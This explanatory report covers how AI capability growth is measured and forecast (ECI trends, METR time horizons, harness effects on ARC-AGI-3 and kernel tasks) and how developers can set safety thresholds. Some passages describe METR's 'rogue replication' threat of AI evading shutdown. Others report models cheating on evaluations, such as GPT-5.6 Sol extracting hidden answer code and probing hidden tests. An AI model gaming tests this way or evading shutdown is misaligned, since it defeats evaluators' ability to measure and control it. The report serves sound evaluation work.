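By September 2026, the ECI trend line for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, and the line for other models by 6. The 14-point rate is the best single piece of evidence for a lasting speed-up, because it comes only from models released on or after the day of the jump. OpenAI's o1 raised the record by another 6 points in the three months after the jump, but even from o1 to Claude Fable 5, 18 months later, the record rose by about 13 points a year.

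Reasoning models may not fully explain the speed-up. The fitted bend comes five months before their release, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, describes the same puzzle in METR's data, where several non-reasoning models are already on the faster line. The bend comes early partly because a line that cannot jump has to start bending before a jump to pass through the scores on both sides. But non-reasoning models had sped up too. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points in the next 12 months. The pace of 6 points a year is an average of these two periods and describes neither well.

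### How reliable the record is

The estimate of the earlier pace is the weakest part of the slope ratio. Only six of the 17 records came before the bend, and three of those date from seven weeks in December 2021 and January 2022. The early scores are also imprecise. In the table Epoch AI used for the two-piece fit, the 90% interval for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than the rise from GPT-4 to o1-mini.

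Epoch AI estimates all model abilities and test difficulties together, so new results can also shift the scores of models that nobody has retested. In July 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more tests, seven of which feed into the index. Between the two tables, OpenAI's o3-pro fell from 148.8 to 147.5 and its GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3.

One revision affected the speed-up. The older table has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a then-record score of 132.3. The newer table lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The older table apparently placed a 4-point rise in the record four months too early, close to the fitted bend. A developer that ties a threshold to the index should therefore calculate the baseline and the new score from the same edition of the table.

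Using only records creates a different problem, because a record can never fall. If a model gets a lucky score, the record stands until another model beats it, and progress seems to pause in the meantime. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 161.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, so the record still stood at the end of August, when the trend line for reasoning models had reached 165. Someone who watched only the record might have thought that progress had stalled, until GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September. That was close to the trend's forecast of 165.3 and well inside its 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8.

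More frequent releases also give models more chances to set a record. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI checked for this by filling in the days between releases with intermediate values, and its main conclusions held.

The most serious doubt is whether the tests still measure the same thing. Developers train models with popular tests in mind, and test makers respond to what models can do. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that the index and METR's measure may have accelerated together in 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement, in which case their agreement would prove little. Ho and colleagues have some evidence against this. They estimated models' abilities separately from tests that developers had publicised and tests that no major developer had reported. The estimates were 0.12 units (about 3 ECI points) higher on the publicised tests, but random divisions of the tests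 often produced gaps of that size. This comparison of score levels doesn't show whether the gap widened after 2024.

Epoch AI also found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. That index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. Still, the measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models on large numbers of problems. The acceleration in the ECI doesn't imply that models' ability to help with biological weapons also improved faster by the same amount.

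### Testing for a break at an unknown date

With so few points, one should also ask whether chance alone could have produced the bend. The usual tool is an F-test, which compares the errors left by a straight line with the errors left by a bent one. If someone had fixed the date of the bend before looking at the data, the statistic would be

F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 3))

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors for the straight line, S₂ is the sum for the bent line, and n is the number of points. A larger F means that the bend improves the fit by more than we would expect from noise. The published details of Epoch AI's fit imply that S₁ is about 237 and S₂ about 138. With 17 points, F is therefore 99 / (138/14), or about 10. Chance alone would produce a value above 4.6 only 5% of the time, and a value above 10 less than 1% of the time.

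But Epoch AI chose the date by trying 5,000 and keeping the one that fitted best, which made a large F more likely to arise by chance. The result therefore needs a stricter critical value, one that only 5% of straight-line histories would exceed at their own best-fitting date. Moving the bend by a day hardly changes the line, so the 5,000 dates amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. For records spaced like these, an approximate calculation puts the stricter critical value at about 9, roughly twice the ordinary one. The probability of F reaching 10 by chance rises to about 4%.

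The bend therefore narrowly passes the stricter test. The wrong date for Gemini 1.5 Pro does not explain this result, since F rises to about 12 if Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces that model in the list of records, as the newer table implies. But the calculation assumes that the records' errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same tests contribute to many of the scores.

A developer can find the right critical value for its own data by simulation. It generates thousands of histories in which progress follows a straight line with noise, searches each one for the best bend, and notes the value of F that only 5% of them exceed. The simulation should repeat every choice the analyst made with the real data, including any search for the starting year that gave the clearest bend.

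Epoch AI also compared the lines using two standard criteria that weigh goodness of fit against the number of parameters. The bent line scored better on both, and it still did so in about 90% of resampled datasets on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The date of the bend counts as one extra parameter in both, which probably understates how much flexibility the search for that date adds.

Every version of the test also assumes a single, sudden change. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short web version of the paper, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual. A gradual change would take longer to confirm because the first scores after it began would lie close to the old line.

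### Dividing a surprise into lasting and passing parts

A break test needs a fair number of later scores. A developer that has just seen one surprisingly high score can't wait for them, and has to decide how much of the surprise to believe. A local-level filter gives an answer. It assumes that each score is the sum of a true level and some passing noise, and that the true level itself shifts between one score and the next:

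score(t) = level(t) + noise(t)

level(t+1) = level(t) + shift(t)

The answer depends on q, the variance of the shifts divided by the variance of the noise. The larger q is, the more a surprise tends to reflect a real shift in the level rather than noise.

Let p be the variance of the forecast of the level just before a new score arrives, measured in units of the noise variance. The new score reduces this uncertainty from p to p/(p + 1), and the next shift then adds q. After enough scores the two effects balance, so that p = p/(p + 1) + q. Solving for p gives

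p = (q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

gain = p / (p + 1)

The gain is the share of a surprise that the filter counts as lasting. If q is 1, p is 1.62 and the gain is 0.62, so the filter counts 3.7 points of a 6-point surprise as lasting. If q is 0.1, p is 0.37 and the gain is 0.27, so it counts only 1.6 points. In September 2024, the actual result was nearly 5 points above what the old pace predicted, a slightly smaller surprise.

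Later scores correct the first estimate. If the next two scores are also 6 points above the old level, the estimate with q at 0.1 rises from 1.6 to 2.8 and then to 3.7. A filter with q at 1 reaches 3.7 after just one high score.

This version has no steady growth in it, so it can recognise a one-off rise in level but not a change of pace. To cover both, we add a slope that can also change over time:

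level(t+1) = level(t) + slope(t) + shift(t)

slope(t+1) = slope(t) + change(t)

Each surprise now updates the estimates of both the level and the slope, with a separate gain for each. Suppose a new score arrives every quarter, the level is 130 and the slope is 2 points a quarter, or 8 a year. The forecast for the next score is 132, but the actual score is 138. The gains are 0.6 for the level and 0.2 for the slope. These values are right if the variances of the shifts and the slope changes are 0.2 and 0.1 times the noise variance. The new estimate of the level is 132 + 0.6 × 6 = 135.6, and the slope rises to 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 points a quarter, or 12.8 a year.

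That is a large change of pace to infer from one score, and it may be wrong. If the jump was a one-off and scores then rise by 2 points a quarter as before, the estimated pace climbs further, to 13.8 points a year, before it starts to fall. A year after the jump it is still 10.4, although the true pace stayed at 8. If the true pace doubled instead, the estimate reaches 16.5 within two quarters, compared with 13.0 by then after a one-off jump. Even with no noise in the later scores, the filter takes about half a year to separate the two cases clearly.

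Choosing q is harder. In principle, q can be estimated from the data, because high scores tend to fall back when it is small and persist when it is large. But the September 2026 table contains only 13 record-setting reasoning models, which give only 12 changes. With so few, an estimated gain of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.27, even in the simple filter without a slope. The 95% range for the gain runs from about 0.1 to its maximum of 1, so the lasting part of a 6-point surprise could be anywhere from less than 1 point to all 6. In short series, the best-fitting q can also be exactly zero even when the level really does shift.

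A developer can reduce this problem by measuring the noise separately. For example, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. The developer then has to estimate only the size of the shifts, although some of the error is common to many models and does not behave like independent noise. The developer should also give the filter the scores of every leading model, because a series of record highs leaves out the falls that would indicate a small q. It can then run the filter with several values of q and see whether its decision changes. If the decision does change, someone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm should give more weight to the higher values.

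### What "twice the usual pace" means

A rule based on the slope ratio needs a base period, and the ECI offers several reasonable ones.

| Base period | Usual pace, in ECI points a year | Twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025, non-reasoning models only | 6 | 12 |
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 16 |
| December 2021 to December 2025, as one straight line | 11 | 22 |
| September 2024 to June 2026, reasoning models only | 14 | 28 |
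| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15 | 30 |

If the record rose by 20 points in the next year, the rise would exceed the limit under the first two baselines and fall short under the other three. A developer could choose almost any of these in good faith, so a promise to act at "twice the usual pace" means little unless the developer specifies the baseline period. This matters in practice because Anthropic uses its own version of the index to look for an acceleration, and according to Globaia, METR has estimated that progress at the company has about doubled.

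The right baseline period depends on what the rule is for. If a developer is worried that models will improve faster than it can build safeguards, the absolute pace matters, and a baseline from before 2024 is appropriate because it does not rise when progress speeds up. But with that baseline, the limit of 16 points a year is very close to the pace since 2024, which Epoch AI puts between 13 and 18. Small measurement errors would keep pushing the estimate above the limit and back below it.

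If a developer instead wants to detect a new cause of progress, such as AI systems that do much of the research themselves, the later baseline is better. Compared with the earlier baseline of 8 points a year, even continuing at the 2025 pace looks like a near-doubling, so the developer could mistake the effects of the 2024 speed-up for those of a new cause.

But if a developer resets its baseline after every lasting change, its standard keeps shifting, as it does for a developer that measures uplift against each year's tools. The pace could go from 8 points a year to 15, then 29, then 55, without doubling in any single step. Adding a fixed limit in points a year would prevent this.

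The assumed pace of growth also affects the safety margin a developer needs below a fixed level of ability. A developer that tests every six months and still assumes 8 points a year would allow for 4 points of growth between tests, but the pace since 2024 implies about 7.5.

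## METR's time horizon: forecasting when a level will be reached

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index, so a developer can use it to measure the pace of progress but not to describe a dangerous model. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A developer could decide that a model able to do a week of an engineer's work unaided would be dangerous, and then estimate when models will reach that level.

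Estimates of when a model will reach a 40-hour horizon range from June 2026 to June 2027, depending on which of METR's published growth rates is applied to the same starting model. In May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best model, so METR could no longer say with confidence whether that model's horizon was below 40 hours.

### From task times to a horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

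Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the chance of success is 80%, is H × 2^(−1.39/β).

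OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.57. The curve predicts that the model has a 69% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But the steep drop in the horizon at high reliability matters for any danger that depends on a long series of steps with no room for error.

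A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the test, which is mostly software. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a 16-hour software horizon might therefore manage only 10 to 24 minutes of such work. A developer worried about another ability would need tasks that test it and data on how long people take to complete them.

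### The horizon that would worry METR

METR uses the horizon to assess two dangers. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causes a very rapid increase in capabilities. The other is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR judged that further incremental development was very unlikely to lead to either.

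In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated that OpenAI's models would stay below a 50% time horizon of 20 hours for the next six months. It added that even a 20-hour horizon was below what it considered necessary for catastrophic risk from these two dangers.

One reason was reliability. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. Such failures would make a tenfold speed-up hard to reach, because engineers would have to read and correct the model's code. If that takes a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, engineers can work at most ten times as fast, even if the model writes instantly. METR thought that checking would take longer than that in at least some areas.

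METR also expected models to do worse in practice than in tests. Models that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools raised experienced programmers' productivity little or not at all. Rogue replication would be harder still, because the model would have to operate while fraud investigators and police tried to stop it.

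In these arguments, the horizon is a rule-out test. If models usually do worse in real work than on METR's tasks, a short horizon is good evidence of safety, but a long one doesn't show that a model can automate research. The arguments also imply that METR's level of concern is above 20 hours. This section uses 40 hours, a working week, as an illustrative danger level.

### How the choice of data moves the date

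If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time needed to reach a level L from a current horizon H₀ is

days = doubling time × log₂(L / H₀)

METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks and gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. Forty hours (2,400 minutes) is about 11.2 times as long, or 3.49 doublings. METR also calculated doubling times for three periods, and each gives a different date for reaching 40 hours.

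| Data used | Doubling time | Date for 40 hours | Expected horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | June 2027 | 8 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | November 2026 | 13 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | June 2026 | 24 hours |

If the right danger level is 80 hours instead of 40, the forecast date moves by only one doubling time, or between three and six and a half months. An error in the doubling time adds up over every doubling still to come, so it matters most when the level is far off.

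The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon ran from 117 to 480 minutes. At the middle growth rate, starting from the lower limit puts the 40-hour date in February 2027, and starting from the upper limit puts it in June 2026. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' estimated horizons by up to a fifth. Reducing GPT-5's horizon by a fifth would delay the date by one to two months.

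Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR's January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or longer. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. Extrapolating the trend since 2023 to a 40-hour horizon gives June 2027 with the old tasks and November 2026 with the new ones, although no model had changed. METR attributes the difference in trend to new tasks that probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

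The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis without treating those times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

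An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, so the ratios between models stay the same. Such an error would not affect a rule about the pace of progress, but it might make a threshold of 40 hours wrong. A developer can partly protect itself by defining the threshold in terms of particular tasks that METR has timed, because any error in the times then affects the threshold and the models' horizons alike. This would not help if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test.

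Doubling a task's length may not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. A model therefore needs to improve less to raise its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

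The best models crossed this easy stretch just when growth seemed to speed up. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. But growth did not return to the old rate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 113 days. So the easy stretch may account for some of the speed-up since 2024, but probably not most of it.

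Later scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also suggest that the pace changed around 2024 and stayed changed. Together these results are a good reason to give the two recent periods more weight than the full record. However, the fastest rate is the least certain, and METR published no interval for it. A developer that needs six months to build safeguards should have started in December 2025 if the fastest rate was right, and in December 2026 if the slowest was. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should have started by December 2025 if they gave the fastest rate at least a 10% chance of being right.

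### Forecasts against results

METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's successors was meant as a worst case. METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models and a range of time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR rounded this up to 20 hours to cover other reasonable ways of doing the calculation, and warned that a breakthrough could lead to a longer horizon.

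The forecast appears to have held for OpenAI's public models. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a horizon of 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, or 13 hours if successes through cheating count, though this is weak evidence because the source is an AI-generated news summary. But the limit for OpenAI's models did not apply to the whole field, and other developers were moving faster. After its March correction, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, and it later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

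METR's worst case was also rather mild. It had the time horizon growing from 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes in the seven months from METR's shifted starting date, which is 2.3 doublings, or one every 91 days. Two months after the forecast, METR's new task set gave an ordinary doubling time of 88.6 days since 2024.

Researchers can also forecast a test score in two steps, by first forecasting a general measure of ability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, from its release date. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a test score. They back-tested this method and five others on 38 models.

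The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models, compared with 12.5 for a direct forecast from the release date. Replacing the Arena rating with a summary of several test scores reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points. Pimpale and colleagues preferred the Arena rating because almost every leading public model had one. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, so forecasts a year ahead may have larger errors.

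Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, in January 2026. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* gives that model's score as 77.9% in November 2025. The forecast curve implies roughly 84% for that month, so the prediction was about 6 points too high, which is within its usual error. Pimpale and colleagues had thought the forecast was more likely to be too low because it didn't account for reasoning models. Errors in the test, which cause it to reject some correct answers, may have lowered scores.

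A small error in a score can still produce a large error in the predicted date. Near 90%, the forecast curve rises by little more than a point a month, so a 6-point error corresponds to almost five months. Near 50%, it rises by nearly 4 points a month, so the same error corresponds to less than two months. Anyone predicting when models will cross a threshold should therefore choose a test on which the threshold falls near the middle of the scale.

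The forecast date also depends on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues expected well-elicited models to reach 90% around March 2026 and models in the simple harness to reach it in January 2028. A forecast based on scores from a simple harness could therefore be nearly two years late for someone using a better harness.

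Expert forecasts are another alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026. METR's figure for Mythos Preview was already 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes in August 2025, so the panel's median implies a doubling about every 170 days, much slower than the pace since 2024. The Institute's experts had also expected AI progress in virology to be slower than it was.

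These forecasts cover different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show which method is best. The panel and the long-run trend both underestimated how fast horizons would grow, while the two-step forecast somewhat overestimated progress on a test where scores were close to the maximum. Because the errors went in both directions, forecasts are more useful for deciding when a developer should test next than for judging whether a model is safe.

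### When models outgrow the test

METR's tasks can only measure time horizons up to a limit. In November 2025, METR estimated this limit by combining the best result any model had achieved on each task. A hypothetical model with all these results would have a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR thought might be faulty. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

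Only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more. Solving three of those five instead of two raises a model's success rate from 40% to 60%. If β is still about 0.57, that one extra success multiplies the horizon implied by those five tasks by about 2.7. The lengths of long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

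Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. METR scored the results in three ways.

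| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which would be more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice changed the horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

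Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

For a danger level of 40 hours, the choice of how to score cheating attempts could decide whether a developer acts. Under METR's usual rule, 40 hours is the top of the interval, so there is about a 2.5% chance that the horizon is longer. A developer would act only if it thought a miss at least 39 times as bad as a false alarm. If METR leaves out the cheating attempts, and the errors on each side follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance is roughly 75%. The developer should then act even if it thought a false alarm twice as bad as a miss. A threshold policy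 should therefore specify how to score cheating before anyone sees the results. METR also thinks that its prompts and the wording of its tasks affect how often models cheat, so testers may be able to reduce cheating by rerunning the affected tasks with clearer rules.

METR concluded that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Sol's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly below the record at the time, supports this. But a trend can't show that a particular model has not broken it, so METR's conclusion depends mostly on the test scores OpenAI provided. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

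### Using a lower bound

A result of "at least 16 hours" is enough to trigger any threshold at or below 16 hours, but it cannot rule out that a model has reached 40 hours. It can still help to choose between growth rates. By April 2026, the rate since 2019 would have produced a horizon of about 8 hours, and the rate since 2023 about 13 hours. Mythos Preview's lower bound is twice the 8-hour projection, which is strong evidence against the rate since 2019, the slowest. It is only about a quarter above the 13-hour projection, which is well within the uncertainty in GPT-5's starting value.

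The main remedy is to set the trigger low enough to measure. Because horizons grow by multiplication, the safety margin becomes a division:

trigger = danger level / (growth before the next test × measurement error)

If tests are six months apart, horizons grow by a factor of about 4.2 between tests at the fastest doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is reasonable for measurement error, because METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. If the danger level is 40 hours, the trigger is then 40 / (4.2 × 2.3), or a little over 4 hours. At the slowest rate, horizons grow by a factor of 1.9, and the trigger is about 9 hours.

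Both triggers are within the range that METR's tasks can measure. Without the allowance for error, the slower rate would give a trigger of 21 hours, which METR could not have measured reliably. The drawback of a low trigger is that it takes effect early. GPT-5 would have stayed below a 4-hour trigger, but Claude Opus 4.5 would have exceeded it in November 2025, seven months before the projected date for reaching 40 hours at the fastest rate and 19 months before the projected date at the slowest.

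A developer can also switch to the 80% horizon, which remains measurable for longer. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in April 2026, 1.4 doublings short of 8 hours. Depending on the growth rate, models would reach 8 hours between August 2026 and January 2027. The true ratio may differ, and both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so switching extends the test's range but does not fully remove its limits.

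Evaluators who use records of real work don't run out of test tasks, and these records are closer to the danger METR has in mind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore had a 50% horizon of perhaps two hours in October, a small fraction of the horizon METR had measured for Mythos Preview months earlier.

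Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this kind of data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right that the forecasts overstate it, as METR's own warnings would lead us to expect. The evidence that the gap is growing is less clear. Logistic curves through OpenAI's two pairs of figures suggest that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours in seven months, or one doubling every five months. That is slower than the recent growth METR reports but faster than the growth it reports since 2019. The calculation is rough, because it uses only two points for each date and the mix of tasks may have changed. Naam uses the 80% horizon and finds much slower growth.

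A developer could use internal records like these as a second trigger, for instance by adding safeguards once agents complete half of all day-long research tasks unaided. But outsiders can't easily check a company's figures, and the records show a high success rate only once agents are already doing the work, whereas a test can give warning before a developer uses a model widely.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, reports further rapid gains and growing difficulty in measuring them. METR has added much longer tasks to its test, and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's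 staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Failures like these can again rule out a danger. A model that can't design a useful experiment is unlikely to replace the researchers who do, however long its time horizon on programming tasks. This evidence is more expensive to collect because experts have to grade each answer, and it is reliable only if they apply the same standards to every model.

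## ARC-AGI-3 and SWE-bench Verified: estimating where a score settles

METR's tasks became too short to measure Mythos Preview, but a score can mislead long before a model reaches the top of a test. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with one harness and 99.9% with another. A developer with a threshold of 80% could have concluded that the model was below the threshold or far above it, depending on the harness.

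The developer needs the settled level, the score that thorough testing would eventually reach. Two limits determine it. The model's limit is the best score it can get with good tools and plenty of computing time. The test's limit is the highest score any model can earn honestly, which is below 100% if some problems are faulty. A first score is often well below both.

### One model, two harnesses

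ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which summarises long conversations to shorten them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

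| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's worst result with the second harness is 34 points above its best with the first.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens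 (the word fragments a model writes).

Comparisons between models are misleading when the harnesses differ. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92.

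### Which score to compare with the threshold

Anthropic faced the same choice in a test that bears more directly on safety, in which a model must speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy calculation in AI training. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard harness and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. By that estimate, the first result represents a little less than eight hours of expert work and the second more than 40.

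The standard harness allows fair comparisons. ARC Prize uses its own so that every company's model is tested through the same minimal interface. A developer measuring the pace of progress also needs a standard harness, because switching to a better one halfway through the record would look like faster progress. A harness built for one test may also raise the score on that test and little else.

But a model that is dangerous only with an unusual harness is still dangerous, because people who want to misuse it will look for the tools that work best, and some of those tools come with the product. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products, since these best match real use. For Astra, that makes 99.9% the more relevant figure for most purposes, although ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous ability.

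A capability threshold based on harm should therefore use the best score that testers can obtain, while a rule about the pace of progress should use scores from an unchanged harness. Reporting both takes little extra work, and the gap between them shows how far the standard score might understate a model's capability. On the kernel task the ratio was about 2.2, so a developer that could run only the standard harness might lower a trigger of 300-fold to about 133-fold. Opus 4.6's 190-fold result would have exceeded the lower trigger.

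Anthropic wrote that the higher figure suggested "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling". It said its case for ruling out dangerous autonomy was weaker than for any earlier model, and it chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage. It still concluded, mainly from a staff survey, that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

A single kernel result is also noisy, because Anthropic reports the best of many attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.5 reached a 252-fold speed-up with the standard harness, well above Opus 4.6's result, though few people would call it the stronger model. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard harness in April. Two months earlier, an experimental harness had already produced a slightly larger speed-up from the previous model.

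### Extrapolating over effort

A developer can't try every harness or pay for unlimited computing time, but it can test at several levels of effort and estimate where the score will settle. Suppose a model scores 40 on an invented test, 55 with ten times the computing time, and 62.5 with a hundred times. The first gain is 15 points and the second is half that, 7.5. If each further tenfold increase also adds half as much as the one before, the next gains will be 3.75, 1.875 and so on, which add up to another 7.5 points, and the score will settle at 70.

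In general, if the last gain is g and each gain is r times the previous one,

settled score = last score + g × r / (1 − r)

Here g is 7.5 and r is 0.5, which gives 62.5 + 7.5 = 70. A developer with a threshold of 65 should treat this model as likely to cross it, even though no test has yet produced a score that high.

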